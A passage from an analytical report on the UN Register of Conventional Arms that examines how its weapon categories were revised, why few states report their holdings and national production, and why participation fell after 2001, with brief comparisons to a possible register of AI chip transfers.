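The categories first changed in 2003, eleven years after the panel set them. The group lowered the minimum calibre for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres, which brought in the 81- and 82-millimetre mortars that many infantry units carry. It also added portable air-defence missiles, which one or two people can carry and fire.

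The missiles were a more awkward addition because the 1992 panel had excluded ground-to-air missiles as defensive. The 2003 group didn't reopen that question but added the portable ones "on an exceptional basis". The Register therefore covers a missile that a soldier can carry on one shoulder but not a long-range air-defence battery, which matters far more to most air forces planning an attack. The 2016 group considered a proposal to include ground-to-air missiles generally but could not agree on it.

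In 2006 the next group lowered the tonnage threshold for warships from 750 to 500 tonnes, as García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) confirm in *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The original resolution had set the threshold at 850 tonnes, so it fell by about two-fifths in fifteen years.

| What changed | Before | After | Expert group |
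|---|---|---|---|
| Large-calibre artillery | 100 mm and above | 75 mm and above | 2003 |
| Portable air-defence missiles | Excluded with other ground-to-air missiles | A subcategory of missiles and launchers | 2003 |
| Small arms and light weapons | Not mentioned | Optional background information | 2003 |
| Warships | 750 tonnes and above | 500 tonnes and above | 2006 |
| Armed drones with fixed wings | Not mentioned, though states had advice from 2013 to report them as combat aircraft | A named subcategory of combat aircraft | 2016 |
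| Small arms and light weapons | Optional background information | A separate form alongside the seven categories, at first on trial | 2016 |
| Armed drones with rotors | Not mentioned, though states had advice from 2013 to report them as attack helicopters | Named in the attack helicopter category | 2019 or 2022 |

### Small arms and the seven-plus-one formula

The groups have spent more time on a proposed full category for small arms and light weapons than on any other proposal. Rifles and machine guns have more to do with civil wars and violent crime than with the surprise attacks that the Register's founders had in mind. But for many governments in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, such weapons diverted from legal to illegal sales are a more pressing threat than a neighbour's tanks.

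The groups moved slowly towards these governments' position. In 2003 they got permission for states "in a position to do so" to add data on transfers of small arms made for military use. The 2006 group designed an optional form for this data. The 2009 group asked the Secretary-General to find out whether the lack of a full category for small arms was putting states off reporting altogether, and the 2013 group asked again. Between 2013 and 2015 only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied.

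By 2016 the arguments on both sides were familiar. Supporters of a full category for small arms pointed out that other reporting schemes already covered these weapons, that the groups had been discussing the subject for sixteen years, and that repeated consultations had shown it was important. Opponents answered that six replies were too few to base a decision on. They also wanted the Register to remain a list of weapons for offensive operations, and worried that some governments would stop reporting rather than disclose what rifles their forces had bought.

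The opponents' most practical argument was that a full small-arms category would burden countries that file nil reports. A small country that buys no tanks or aircraft can fill in its submission in a few minutes, but almost every country imports some firearms, so many would have had to collect data from their police and armed forces or else send nothing. The supporters thought that a more relevant Register would give these countries a reason to do the work. Neither side had much evidence, although 54 percent of submissions in 2015 included small-arms data, which suggests that states that were already reporting could manage the extra work.

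The group settled on the seven-plus-one formula. States would report small arms in parallel with the seven categories, but on a separate form rather than in an eighth row on the main one. The group also softened the request by having the Secretary-General "appeal" to states in a position to provide the data. The arrangement would run on trial until the next group had reviewed the response.

The trial continued past its deadline. Two other groups had met and finished since it began by the time Schiaffino addressed the new group in December 2024, and she still described the Register as covering seven main categories "as well as small arms and light weapons". UNODA now presents the scheme under the heading "7+1" and tells states that it requests both kinds of data each year. In practice, the supporters got most of what they wanted, since a government willing to report its rifle imports has a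 form for doing so. They did not get equal status for small arms and light weapons, and the opponents kept a distinction they could point to if anyone tried to use the Register's categories for something else.

### Proposals that went nowhere

Other proposals would have added equipment that extends the reach of armed forces but does not necessarily fire weapons. China had pressed to include some of this equipment in 1992, and versions of the idea were still circulating in 2016. One proposal would have added aircraft for refuelling and for dropping troops or supplies by parachute. Others covered troop-carrying helicopters, tank transporters and armoured bridge-laying vehicles.

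The military case for including them is good. A fighter that can refuel in the air can reach more distant targets, and tanks are not much use for an invasion if they can't cross a river. The 2016 group nevertheless passed these proposals on to its successor without recording any argument against them or naming anyone who opposed them. The burden on reporting states may be part of the explanation, since the countries with the largest fleets of tankers and transport aircraft are mostly the large military powers, which have the least to gain from a fuller list. It may also have mattered that many of these aircraft and vehicles closely resemble civilian models, which makes it harder to write a clear definition.

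The same group also considered separate proposals to lower the artillery calibre limit to 50 or 35 millimetres, count warships from 150 tonnes, and remove the weight limit for tanks. Removing the tank limit would have changed little, because tanks below 16.5 tonnes already count as armoured combat vehicles. The artillery proposal became part of the dispute over small arms, because a 35-millimetre limit would have indirectly brought some light weapons into a main category.

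The earliest demand to fail was that the Register cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Algeria and Syria had complained in 1991 that it left these weapons out, and after the 1994 review the Assembly asked states for their views on transparency about them. In 2000 the expert group agreed that the Register covered only conventional arms and returned the question to the Assembly. The group didn't say who had pressed for that answer, but it is hard to see how it could have reached another, since any nuclear-armed member could have withheld its consent. A proposal to request data on national production on the same terms as data on imports also failed, for reasons that went beyond how the categories were drafted.

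### Armed drones, from first strikes to a definition

Armed drones are the best test of how quickly the groups can respond to a new weapon, because they clearly belonged in the Register and no large bloc of states opposed including them on principle. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in October 2001. The Register's definition of a combat aircraft at the time did not say whether a pilot had to be on board, so a government could reasonably have reported an armed drone as an aircraft or left it out.

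| Step | Year | Years since the first strikes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States uses armed drones in combat | 2001 | 0 |
| An expert group first discusses them | 2006 | 5 |
| A group advises states to report them under the existing aircraft and helicopter categories | 2013 | 12 |
| A group adds fixed-wing armed drones to the definition of combat aircraft | 2016 | 15 |

Disagreement caused only part of this delay. The group that met in 2003 could hardly have known how far the weapon would spread, and the three-year cycle meant that the next chance came in 2006. By then the members knew about the problem, but they took another seven years to give states a clear instruction and ten to amend the definition. They discussed the subject in 2009 but put it off, and the next group met after four years instead of the usual three.

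The 2013 advice was probably the more important step because it clarified where officials should enter a drone without changing the categories. The 2016 amendment made this permanent by renaming the category "Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles" and dividing it into manned and unmanned aircraft. The unmanned half is slightly narrower because a drone counts only if it was designed, equipped or modified to attack targets with weapons, while reconnaissance and electronic-warfare versions of a manned combat aircraft also count.

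The expert groups took longer to add rotary-wing drones. In 2016 members considered a complete draft that would have amended the helicopter category in the same way. They did not adopt it because they had seen little evidence that states were buying and selling such drones, and they asked their successors to monitor the trade and the technology. In the meantime, states could identify any rotary-wing drones in the comments column. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because the new definition would have helped to reveal the transfers that members wanted evidence of. The 2019 or 2022 group must have made the amendment, since García García and colleagues, writing in February 2025, describe it as already made.

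After a group amends a definition, readers still have to wait for the data. Once the Assembly had received the 2016 report, the next submissions were due in May 2017 and covered deliveries made in 2016. The new subcategory could therefore be used to track the spread of armed drones only from about fifteen years after it began.

A delay like this does limited harm with tanks and artillery, which change slowly. It would do more harm with AI chips, because the computation a dollar buys would double about five or six times in the twelve years it took to get a clear instruction on drones.

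### Sea drones and the 2025 review

The group that met in 2024 and 2025 faced a very similar problem with uncrewed military vessels. García García and colleagues found 60 programmes to develop such vessels in 17 countries. They verified 43 attacks by armed uncrewed vessels from 2019 to 2024, including one in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. Nearly all took place in the Black Sea, where Ukraine and Russia are at war, or in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked shipping.

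Hardly any of these vessels count as warships under the Register. Most weigh ten tonnes or less, and none of those whose weight the researchers could establish exceeded 500 tonnes. A lighter vessel counts if it carries missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres, but these generally don't. A typical one is a small boat full of explosives that blows up when it hits its target. It can disable a warship that a government would have to report, but a government could import hundreds of these boats without having to report them.

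The researchers offered the group four options:

- States could note in their submissions that a vessel is uncrewed, if it already meets the definition of a warship.
- The group could lower the limits for all warships.
- It could give uncrewed vessels their own subcategory and limits, as earlier groups had done for aerial drones.
- It could create a new main category.

The first option would be the easiest to agree on but would reveal almost nothing, because so few of the vessels meet the definition. Limits low enough to cover a ten-tonne drone would also cover many small crewed patrol boats. A new main category would be simple, but supporters of including small arms had been asking for one since 2000. The remaining option is the subcategory, which has a precedent and would keep the number of main categories at seven.

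The group did hear the case. Sarah Grand-Clément, who co-wrote the paper, was on the programme for the first week, and Paul Holtom, another co-author, was the group's technical consultant, as he had been in 2016. But this was a late start, since the paper cites a 2017 analysis of an explosive drone boat built in Yemen, published seven years before the group met. UNODA's online list of categories, which cites no Assembly resolution later than 2022, has the heading "Warships" with no mention of uncrewed vessels.

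The 2025 group did recommend one change that affects every category. It advised states to give the designation, model or type of the weapons they transfer, according to *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Guedes Gonçalves Costa and Holtom, 2026), another UNIDIR paper.

The Brazilian and Italian experts argued for reporting model names in 1992, and the 1997 group encouraged states to use the "Remarks" column. A plain recommendation came only in 2025, and states can still ignore it. But it may improve the Register more than another lower limit would, because a reader who has the model name doesn't need to wait for a group to redraw the boundaries between weapon categories.

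On 24 October 2025, Russia's delegate told the First Committee that Russia valued the Register but was sceptical of some countries' attempts to widen its scope, according to the UN transcript *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate complained that others had used the Register for purposes outside its remit, such as defining what an arms embargo covers.

An unnamed member had raised the same worry about small arms in 2016. Others replied that the Security Council had used the definitions for embargoes in only two cases, and that it could choose whichever categories suited the situation. The reply is fair, and Russia can veto an embargo anyway. Still, the complaint explains why a government might resist a category that it would be free to leave blank, since others can use an agreed UN definition in binding rules.

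### What consensus achieved and what it cost

On the more favourable reading of this record, consensus kept the major powers in the Register. All five permanent members of the Security Council took part in the 2016 group and accepted its definition of an armed drone, including the United States and China, which both made such weapons. As of that year, no state had ever voted against a General Assembly resolution on the Register. The Register depends on a few large exporters to reveal most of the trade, so a longer list of categories would have been less useful than the short one if those exporters had ignored it.

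The less favourable reading is that the list stayed close to the 1991 version because every member had a veto. All seven original headings are still recognisable. The groups agreed most easily on small changes, such as adding ships between 500 and 750 tonnes, and left out the refuelling aircraft and transport equipment that strongly affect how far an army can advance. They also stopped short of making small arms a full category.

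Both readings are accurate descriptions. No group has tried to outvote the major powers, so nobody can test whether they would have left. There is some reason to doubt that they would have. States already send incomplete submissions, which the 2016 group accepted as a consequence of voluntary reporting and better than no report, so a government that disliked a new category could have skipped it. But Russia's complaint about embargoes shows that at least one large exporter cares about what is on the list as well as what it has to fill in.

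Consensus seems a sensible rule for deciding what kinds of weapon belong in the Register, where the backing of the big exporters matters and the answer rarely changes, but a poor one for keeping technical limits up to date. The groups used it for both, so changing the calibre limit for a gun by 25 millimetres needed the same unanimous agreement as adding a category. The 2013 advice on drones came closest to avoiding this problem, because the group told states how to apply the existing definitions and left the rewriting for later, but it still took a full expert group and three weeks of meetings.

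## Why states rarely report weapons they hold or make themselves (1991 to 2025)

The expert groups rewrote several weapon definitions but did not close a larger gap in the Register. The General Assembly requests data on transfers but only invites states "in a position to do so" to add their holdings and national production. UNODA still treated both as background information in its call for data on 2024.

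### How many states accept the invitation

By 2016, 170 states had taken part in the Register at least once. Only 54 had ever reported their holdings and only 48 their national production, according to that year's report by the UN expert group. The numbers in any single year are much lower.

| Submissions | Total | With holdings | With national production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in 2012 | 52 | about 20 | about 10 |
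| Sent in 2013 | 69 | 25 | about 11 |
| Sent in 2014 | 59 | about 22 | about 10 |
| Sent in 2015 | 54 | 25 | about 10 |
| Covering 2018 | 43 | 18 | 9 |
| Covering 2021, by August 2022 | 40 | – | 4 |

The approximate figures are calculated from percentages that the 2016 group published. The 2018 figures come from *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman, 2020), in which three SIPRI researchers examined how openly states report the weapons they acquire. The 2021 figures come from UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), which was published while states could still submit late reports.

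In the foreword to a 2000 United Nations report on the Register, the Secretary-General welcomed a "promising trend" of more reporting on holdings and national production. But reports on national production later fell from an average of 21 a year in 2008–2011 to 10 a year in 2012–2015. Reports on holdings stayed roughly level over the same period, even though fewer states were taking part in the Register.

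Few states report national production, partly because many don't make tanks, combat aircraft or warships. Most of the 23 states that reported only transfers for 2018 had no industry that could build most of the weapons in the Register's categories. Reporting by the large producers matters more. Germany and Japan reported both holdings and national production every year. The United States had reported both from the start, and France usually did but skipped some years, including 2018. China, Russia and India reported their transfers but not their holdings or national production.

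States that accept the invitation to report may still reveal little. The United States gives only a total for each category. For 2017 it reported acquiring eight warships from its own shipyards. Wezeman and colleagues found from US government sources that these included a lightly armed 260-tonne patrol vessel and a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier. Other states could not judge the military effect of the acquisitions from the total alone. However, of the 18 states that reported holdings for 2018, 12 described the weapons.

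### Importers in view, producers out of sight

SIPRI attributes 90 percent of the volume of arms exports in 2015–2019 to ten states, and nine of them reported their exports for 2018. A state that imports weapons therefore conceals little by not reporting them, but a state that builds its own tanks can keep them out of the Register, because no other government has a delivery to report.

Exporters' reports reveal only some of the weapons that importers receive. Open sources confirm that Russia delivered two submarines to Algeria in 2018 and that China delivered three frigates to Algeria in 2015–2016 and six combat aircraft to Sudan in 2017–2018. Russia and China left these deliveries out of their submissions, and Algeria and Sudan have never reported to the Register, so it has no record of the deliveries.

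Imported weapons can also go unreported when the importing state assembles them at home. India acquired about 252 Su-30MKI combat aircraft, the mainstay of its air force, from Russia between 2002 and 2018. India reported importing 72 of them, and Russia reported exporting 52. Factories in India assembled or partly built most of the fleet, which probably explains why up to about 180 aircraft are missing from the Register.

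Pakistan has moved in the same direction, so its suppliers' submissions now show less of what it acquires. Between 2011 and 2017 the United Arab Emirates assembled six corvettes with components from several European states, and none of the six can be traced to any submission. UNIDIR observes that many states are turning to such arrangements. The Register therefore shows which countries buy finished weapons better than it shows which countries depend on foreign suppliers. A register of chip transfers would have the same gap for chips made at home.

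### The charge of discrimination

Cuba and other importing states complained about this imbalance in 1991, and it has come up in the expert groups ever since. The 2016 group considered whether some states were staying away because the Register was "inherently discriminatory", and the objection came up again in 2019 and 2022. The SIPRI researchers agree that the Register discriminates against states without an arms industry, and in 2020 they suggested that this perception might be one reason participation had fallen.

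The complaint describes the rules accurately, but it is much less clear whether the imbalance stops states from reporting. The best direct evidence comes from SIPRI's 2023 interviews with officials in South East Asia, a region that relies heavily on imported weapons. Wezeman and colleagues report that the officials acknowledged the imbalance but did not think it harmed the Register's wider purpose, and that it played no part in their discussions about whether to submit a report.

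SIPRI had sought views from the region's 11 states and received replies from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore. Three is a very small sample, and the people who fill in forms don't necessarily set policy. The replies are still informative, though, because two of the three states had largely stopped reporting. As of November 2023, the Philippines had sent nothing for any year after 2008, and Malaysia had sent only one submission for the years after 2012. Their officials could easily have blamed discrimination, but the interviewees instead complained about staff moving to other jobs and the short time between the UN's request, typically in February, and the deadline in May.

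Some evidence supports the other side. The average number of states reporting imports fell from 42 a year in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015, while the number reporting exports held steady at about 31. We would expect this pattern if importers resented being singled out, but also if small importing countries had fewer officials to prepare reports, so it doesn't settle the question.

A UNIDIR paper by two advisers to the 2022 expert group takes a middle position. It says that giving national production the same status as imports could show that the Register treats states that make their own weapons and states that import them alike. But the change would probably do little for participation, because many governments lack the staff and procedures to collect even their transfer data. This assessment seems right. Equal treatment is a good reason to change the rules, but it probably won't bring back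 many of the states that have stopped reporting.

### Secrecy, and what governments publish anyway

The most obvious reason for states to withhold data on their holdings is that the data can reveal weaknesses. A low missile total, for instance, suggests how soon an army might run out. The 2016 group accepted that such data were sensitive for some states.

Even the more open governments are especially cautious about reporting missiles. Japan leaves them out of its reports for "reasons of national security", and France has generally given details of its land systems and aircraft but not of its missiles or ships. Both cases support the argument that secrecy discourages reporting, but they also show that a government can withhold the figures it considers dangerous to disclose and still report the rest.

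Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for not reporting when a government publishes similar information at home. Wezeman and colleagues compared what several states had reported to the Register as of 2020 with what those states released in their own documents.

| State | Holdings and national production in the Register | Information on arms procurement published at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Category totals only | Exact numbers of major arms for which the government requests funding |
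| France | Irregular, with less detail on ships and missiles | Most of the missing information, in documents such as Senate budget reports |
| Russia | None | Usually a yearly overview of deliveries by category, sometimes by model |
| India | None | Fairly detailed information, spread over various documents |
| Pakistan | None | Details of the production of selected major arms |
| China | None | No regular, comprehensive documents |
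| Iran | None | No detailed information |

Secrecy convincingly explains why China and Iran don't report this information to the Register, since they don't publish it in their own official documents either. It poorly explains why Russia and India don't report production, because their official documents contain much of the information missing from the Register. The comparison is weaker for holdings, because most of the published material covers purchases rather than the whole stock.

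States do the same with military spending, on a larger scale. SIPRI found government documents for 138 states with spending breakdowns that could indicate how much went on procurement, but only 30 states reported to the UN's voluntary scheme on military spending for 2018. Most of the others were evidently willing to publish figures but did not send them to the UN.

A more specific fear is that data on holdings would give an enemy a list of targets. Register data would be of little use for this because a state can comply by reporting one national total per category. An enemy could learn how many tanks the state has, but not where it keeps them. The fear would be reasonable if the UN asked for an inventory of each base.

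### Reciprocity, forms and the lack of a penalty

A government may also hesitate to disclose its arsenal when its rival will not do the same. India and Pakistan fit this explanation. Neither has ever reported its holdings or national production, and whichever went first would give the other information without getting any in return. But a state can disclose without waiting for its rival. Japan reports every year although China, with which it has a territorial dispute, does not, and Germany reports although Russia does not. Having the United States as an ally may make openness less risky for Japan and Germany.

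European governments have shared more with one another in confidence. The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, agreed to tell one another each year about part of their holdings and their procurement of major arms. Wezeman and colleagues found in 2020 that participation remained high. The OSCE does not publish this data, but it has published its members' reports on arms transfers since 2017. The US Mission to the OSCE's *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025) opens with 30 M1A1 tanks that the United States exported to Poland in 2023.

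The same governments publish their transfers on a public website but share data on their holdings only within the OSCE. They can't be worried only about rivals learning the figures, because some of those rivals are in the OSCE. They seem to want either an equal exchange or protection from public scrutiny, but the OSCE arrangement offers both, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

A similar effort in the Americas suggests that a promise of reciprocity is not enough to get states to report. A regional convention that took effect in 2002 legally requires its parties to notify one another of major weapons they acquire, whether imported or made at home. This is the equal treatment that critics of the Register want. By 2020, 17 of the 35 states in the region's organisation were parties to the convention, and the United States had signed but not ratified it. Wezeman and colleagues found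 no public record of any party reporting an acquisition since 2015.

For years, the lack of a standard form for holdings and national production also made reporting harder. States that did report them used various formats. The UN's online reporting tool had fields for the data, but in 2016 it was available only in English and could not accept documents in a state's own format.

Small arms offer a rough comparison, because states had an optional form for reporting transfers of them from 2006. Between 2003 and 2016, 88 states reported small arms transfers at least once, far more than had reported holdings or national production since 1992. The form may have helped, but far more countries import rifles than build warships, and transfers are less sensitive than stocks. Some 20 to 25 governments a year also reported their holdings without a form, and a state that already publishes its purchases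 could have copied them into its report.

The last explanation is the lack of a penalty for not reporting, but this can't by itself explain why states report transfers more often than national production. States face no penalty for omitting either, yet all 43 participants reported transfers for 2018 and only 9 reported national production. The lack of a penalty matters more in combination with the weaker wording of the invitation to report holdings and production.

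States also gain less from hiding a transfer than from hiding weapons they hold or make themselves, since the other country may report the transfer anyway. A government controls the only official figure for its holdings and national production, so even when it does report, there is no second government's report to compare.

These cases suggest that secrecy about stocks is an obstacle to reporting for some states, especially China, while many others could report more at little risk but see no particular reason to do so.

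### Attempts to strengthen the request

Every expert group since 1994 has considered giving national production a higher status, according to UNIDIR. The first improvement came in 1997, when the group recommended that the Secretary-General's annual reports include whatever data states volunteered on holdings and national production. This made the information easier to find but put no new pressure on states to supply it.

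In 2016 the group examined a proposal to request data on national production on the same basis as data on transfers, but did not adopt it. The group also discussed an optional form for holdings and recommended no change in their status.

The 2019 group discussed national production again and could not agree. Its 15 members came from Argentina, Brazil, China, Croatia, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, Senegal, Singapore, South Africa, Britain and the United States (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work*, 2019). China, India and Russia, three large producers that did not report national production, each had a member. Any one of them could have blocked the change under the consensus rule, though this doesn't prove that one did.

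The General Assembly only invites states to report weapons they hold or make themselves, so a submission that covers only transfers is complete. If the Assembly requested this data, the same submission would have a visible gap, and rivals could ask about it every year. A large producer would face this embarrassment in return for information about smaller states that exporters' reports already largely reveal. Importers had little else to offer, and the effect on participation was too uncertain to be a strong argument for the change.

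In 2022 the next group settled for providing reference forms for both holdings and national production, as a United Nations record of that year's First Committee debate confirms. States may use the forms or "any other method they deem appropriate". The forms addressed the complaint about formats but did not correct the imbalance.

The General Assembly then asked the group that met in 2024 and 2025 to explore how participation in the Register related to its scope and use, which gave members another chance to raise the question. UNODA's online guidance, which lists UN documents up to 2025, gives no sign that they changed the rule. In the guidance, states are still "requested" to report transfers and "may also" provide data on holdings and national production.

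## The rise and fall in the number of states reporting (1993 to 2019)

The Register treated importers and producers unequally from the start, but participation still rose for a decade before it fell. Between 83 and 98 states reported each year in the 1990s, according to the SIPRI study *Reporting on Conventional Arms Transfers and Transfer Controls* (Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, 2020). The number peaked at 124 for 2001 and stayed above 110 for the next five years. By 2012 it had fallen by more than half.

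A submission sent in 2012 covers transfers made in 2011, so publications can list the same count under either year. The table gives both dates. The counts for 2011 and 2012 transfers come from the 2016 UN expert group, and the rest come from SIPRI.

| Year of the transfers | Year submissions were due | States reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 1993–2000 | 83–98 a year |
| 2001 | 2002 | 124 |
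| 2002–2006 | 2003–2007 | 113–123 a year |
| 2011 | 2012 | 52 |
| 2012 | 2013 | 69 |
| 2013 | 2014 | 62 |
| 2014 | 2015 | 56 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 55 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 46 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 52 |
| 2018 | 2019 | 43 |

Early counts are too low because governments often report late. According to United Nations figures, only 21 of the 69 submissions sent in 2013 arrived by the 31 May deadline, and only 16 of 59 did the following year. For 2017 transfers, 36 states reported in time for the Secretary-General's annual report. Wezeman found 48 submissions by March 2019, including four made through an online database the UN had discontinued, and SIPRI later counted 52. For 2018 transfers, SIPRI first counted 35 submissions, then 43 in its 2020 study of arms procurement. The later counts show a decline from 52 to 43, smaller than the decline from 48 to 35 in the earlier counts.

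SIPRI and UNODA differ on the lowest year before the partial recovery of the 2020s. On SIPRI's figures it was 2018, with 43 submissions. UNODA's *Government officials from over 30 countries join workshops* (2025) gives the low point as 46 reports in 2017, which would have covered 2016 transfers. UNODA may have counted nil reports that SIPRI could not see. For 2017 transfers, UNODA counted 60 submissions, but SIPRI could find only 52 online.

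### Who stopped reporting

Most of the states that stopped reporting in the first years of the decline had been submitting nil reports. The table below shows the number of nil reports, calculated from the published percentages and the total number of reports.

| Submissions | Total | Nil reports | Reports of actual transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent in 2007 | 113 | about 60 | about 53 |
| Sent in 2012 | 52 | 13 | 39 |
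| Sent in 2015 | 54 | about 14 | about 40 |
| Covering 2018, by June 2020 | 36 | about 5 | about 31 |

The number of states reporting fell by 59 between 2007 and 2015, and nil reports made up nearly four-fifths of the drop. Few of these states had traded any major weapons, so the Register lost less information than the size of the drop suggests.

The later losses were more damaging. Between the last two rows of the table, the number of states reporting actual transfers and the number submitting nil reports fell by about the same amount. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could not find submissions from four states that had previously reported regularly: Pakistan for 2016 to 2018, France for 2016 and 2018, and China and the United States for 2018.

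Some of the submissions that appear to be missing may have existed. *Transparency in arms transfers*, by Bromley and Wezeman in the 2020 SIPRI Yearbook, counted China and the United States among the states that reported for 2018. UNODA had published submissions in three places on its website, and after it closed an old database in mid-2019, some submissions did not reappear in the new one. In a 2019 United Nations draft resolution, governments noted the concern of that year's expert group that the Secretariat had too few resources to manage the database. A poorly kept archive can therefore make a decline in reporting look larger than it was.

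Most of the decline also came from states outside the OSCE, which includes the United States, Canada and the Central Asian states as well as European countries. According to Bromley and Wezeman's *Transparency in arms transfers*, in the previous year's Yearbook, submissions from OSCE members fell from 52 for 2001 to 40 for 2017, while those from the rest of the world fell from 72 to 8.

The UN's regional figures, which go by year of sending, show when this happened:

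- Africa had 17 states reporting in 2001 and again in 2003, an average of five a year in 2008–2011, and none in 2015.
- Latin America and the Caribbean had 26 of 33 states reporting in 2002 and 16 in 2011. The number dropped to six in 2012 and had recovered only to eight by 2015.
- Asia and the Pacific averaged 19 states a year in 2008–2011 and 10 in 2012–2015. In the second period, Lebanon and Qatar were the only Middle Eastern states that took part.

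Reporting by European states declined later. SIPRI, which defines regions differently from the UN, counted 41 European submissions for 2013, 36 for 2017 and 23 in its first count for 2018. Late submissions probably made that last drop smaller, but Europe accounted for most of the overall fall between 2017 and 2018.

Throughout the decline, large exporters were much more likely to report than large importers. For 2017, nine of the ten largest exporters reported, but only three of the ten largest importers did. Exporters named 86 recipient countries that year, 53 of which did not report. Half of the exporters' 306 entries described deliveries to countries that did not report, so nobody could check them against an importer's report.

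Most countries would probably have few or no AI chip transfers to declare, so participation in a chip register open to every state would depend heavily on how many states filed nil reports. The share of the trade that the submissions cover would be a better measure of success than the number of participants.

### The three-year nil report

The 2016 expert group saw that the number of nil reports and the total had fallen together, so it tried to make nil reports easier to send. It recommended the rolling nil report, which lets a state with no plans to import or export weapons in the seven categories declare this once for up to three years. UN officials still write to the state every year and record it as a participant, but the state has to reply only if a transfer has taken place. Luxembourg, for example, sent a nil report in 2017 that covered 2016 and, in advance, 2017.

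A rolling nil report saves small governments some work, but it is less reliable than an ordinary one because it is partly a forecast rather than a record of a year that has ended. If a government buys armoured vehicles in the second year and forgets to update its declaration, the Register will wrongly show that it bought nothing.

Rolling reports also complicate the participation figures. UNODA said how many rolling reports it had counted for 2016 and 2017 but did not name the states that had sent them. A rise in participation could therefore come from declarations made one or two years earlier.

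### What officials in South East Asia said

The UN's figures show which states stopped reporting but not why. SIPRI's study of South East Asia, where governments had once reported at high rates, suggests some possible reasons. Wezeman and colleagues interviewed officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, and compiled the reporting records of all 11 states in the region for transfers from 1992 to 2022. The three governments replied on condition that SIPRI did not attribute specific views to any of them.

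The project had a UN-administered grant and was also meant to encourage reporting. Officials speaking to researchers who want them to report may cite practical difficulties rather than admit that their government has lost interest, but this bias doesn't affect the reporting records.

Singapore sent 29 submissions in 31 years. The only years missing were 2013 and 2022, and as of November 2023 it could still submit late for 2022. Viet Nam sent 23, of which 16 were nil reports, and Malaysia sent 21. Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand sent between 14 and 16 each, and Myanmar never sent any.

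Nine of the 11 states reported for 2002 and eight for 2003. The number then fell to four for 2005 and recovered slightly before falling further. Only Singapore reported for each year from 2017 to 2020.

This decline differs from the global one. Of the eight states that reported for 2003, three sent nil reports and five reported transfers. By 2017 four of those five had stopped reporting. They were still buying weapons, and the region's share of world arms imports reached 10 percent in 2008–2012, its highest in the 45 years SIPRI examined. Indonesia, which ranked 11th among the world's importers in 2013–2017, submitted no report for any year after 2008.

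The officials complained about the short deadline and staff turnover. New staff may not know why the government used to report or how their predecessors prepared the submission. The officials also said that several agencies have to supply and release the data, on timetables that don't necessarily match the UN's.

Every South East Asian import report since 1995 has gone beyond the minimum by describing the weapons, but the officials SIPRI interviewed did not know how this practice began. An unwritten routine can easily end when the person responsible changes jobs.

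The deadline is a less convincing explanation. Until 1997 it was a month earlier, yet participation was much higher than in the 2010s, and the UN accepts late submissions. Staff turnover and poor coordination probably weren't new either. They can explain why a government that misses one year may not start again, but not why so many governments stopped in the same period.

### Weighing the explanations

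Most of the states that dropped out early had nothing to list. If the work of reporting were the main cause, we would expect the states with the most transfers to drop out first. But even a nil report may require an official to check with several ministries, which may be an obstacle for poor countries. No more than 10 percent of low-income states reported for any year from 2013 to 2018.

Many better-off governments had already compiled the data they didn't send to the Register. For 2018, 34 states shared their Register submissions with one another through the OSCE, but Bromley and Wezeman found that 17 of them had not sent the same document to the UN. Another 33 states, some of which may be among those 17, reported under the Arms Trade Treaty, which asks for almost the same data, but not to the Register. Some submissions may have arrived late or disappeared from the UN's website, but these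 numbers are too large to blame on the difficulty of collecting data.

The treaty's reports can't have started the decline, which began before the first were due in 2016. They may have contributed to the later losses in Europe through reporting fatigue, as officials had several similar forms to send. However, 74 or 75 states reported to at least one of the three schemes for each year from 2016 to 2018, so these governments still seem to have been willing to publish the information.

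The Register's loss of relevance explains more of the decline. A list of tanks has little practical use for a country with no tanks and no neighbour likely to invade. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that a record 120 states reported on a UN programme against illicit small arms in 2018. Among low-income states, the reporting rate rose from 30 percent in 2014 to 53 percent in 2018. Many governments that ignored the Register could evidently complete a UN report on a subject that mattered more to them. The comparison isn't exact, because the small-arms reports describe laws and controls rather than counting shipments.

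But relevance doesn't explain the earlier peak in reporting. Twenty-six Latin American and Caribbean states reported in 2002 and only six in 2012, yet tanks were hardly more important to the Caribbean in 2002 than in 2012. Something else must have persuaded governments to send a form that was of little use to them.

Promotion is a likely explanation for the rise and fall. Organisers held ten regional workshops on the Register between 2001 and 2006 and in 2009: five in Africa, four in Asia and the Pacific, and one in the Americas. More than 100 states reported for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the number fell soon after the main series of workshops ended. African states, whose region had the most workshops, had almost stopped reporting by 2015.

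The match in timing suggests that the workshops increased reporting, but doesn't prove it. Latin America and the Caribbean had only one workshop but reached a higher peak than Africa, and reporting in South East Asia began to fall while the main series of workshops was still under way. The 2000 expert group also recommended a simpler nil form, which may have helped raise the numbers at about the same time. The 2016 group considered a proposal to study the workshops' effects, which suggests that nobody had yet measured them properly.

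"Lack of political will" can mean opposition or low priority, and the evidence points mostly to low priority, since many states that didn't report had voted for the Register. The UN group identified 163 states that had voted for at least one of the General Assembly's 2011 and 2013 resolutions supporting the Register. Of these, 69 sent no submission between 2011 and 2015, though 61 of the 69 had reported in earlier years. Of the 96 states that had co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 sent nothing.

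Reporting most likely fell because many governments had never gained much from it and did it only when someone kept asking. When promotion declined, staff turnover and other paperwork were enough to make them stop. Deliberate refusal may explain some of the important gaps, especially among large importers in the Middle East, but many of those states had rarely reported in the first place, so their absence kept participation low without causing it to fall.

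### China's suspension over Taiwan

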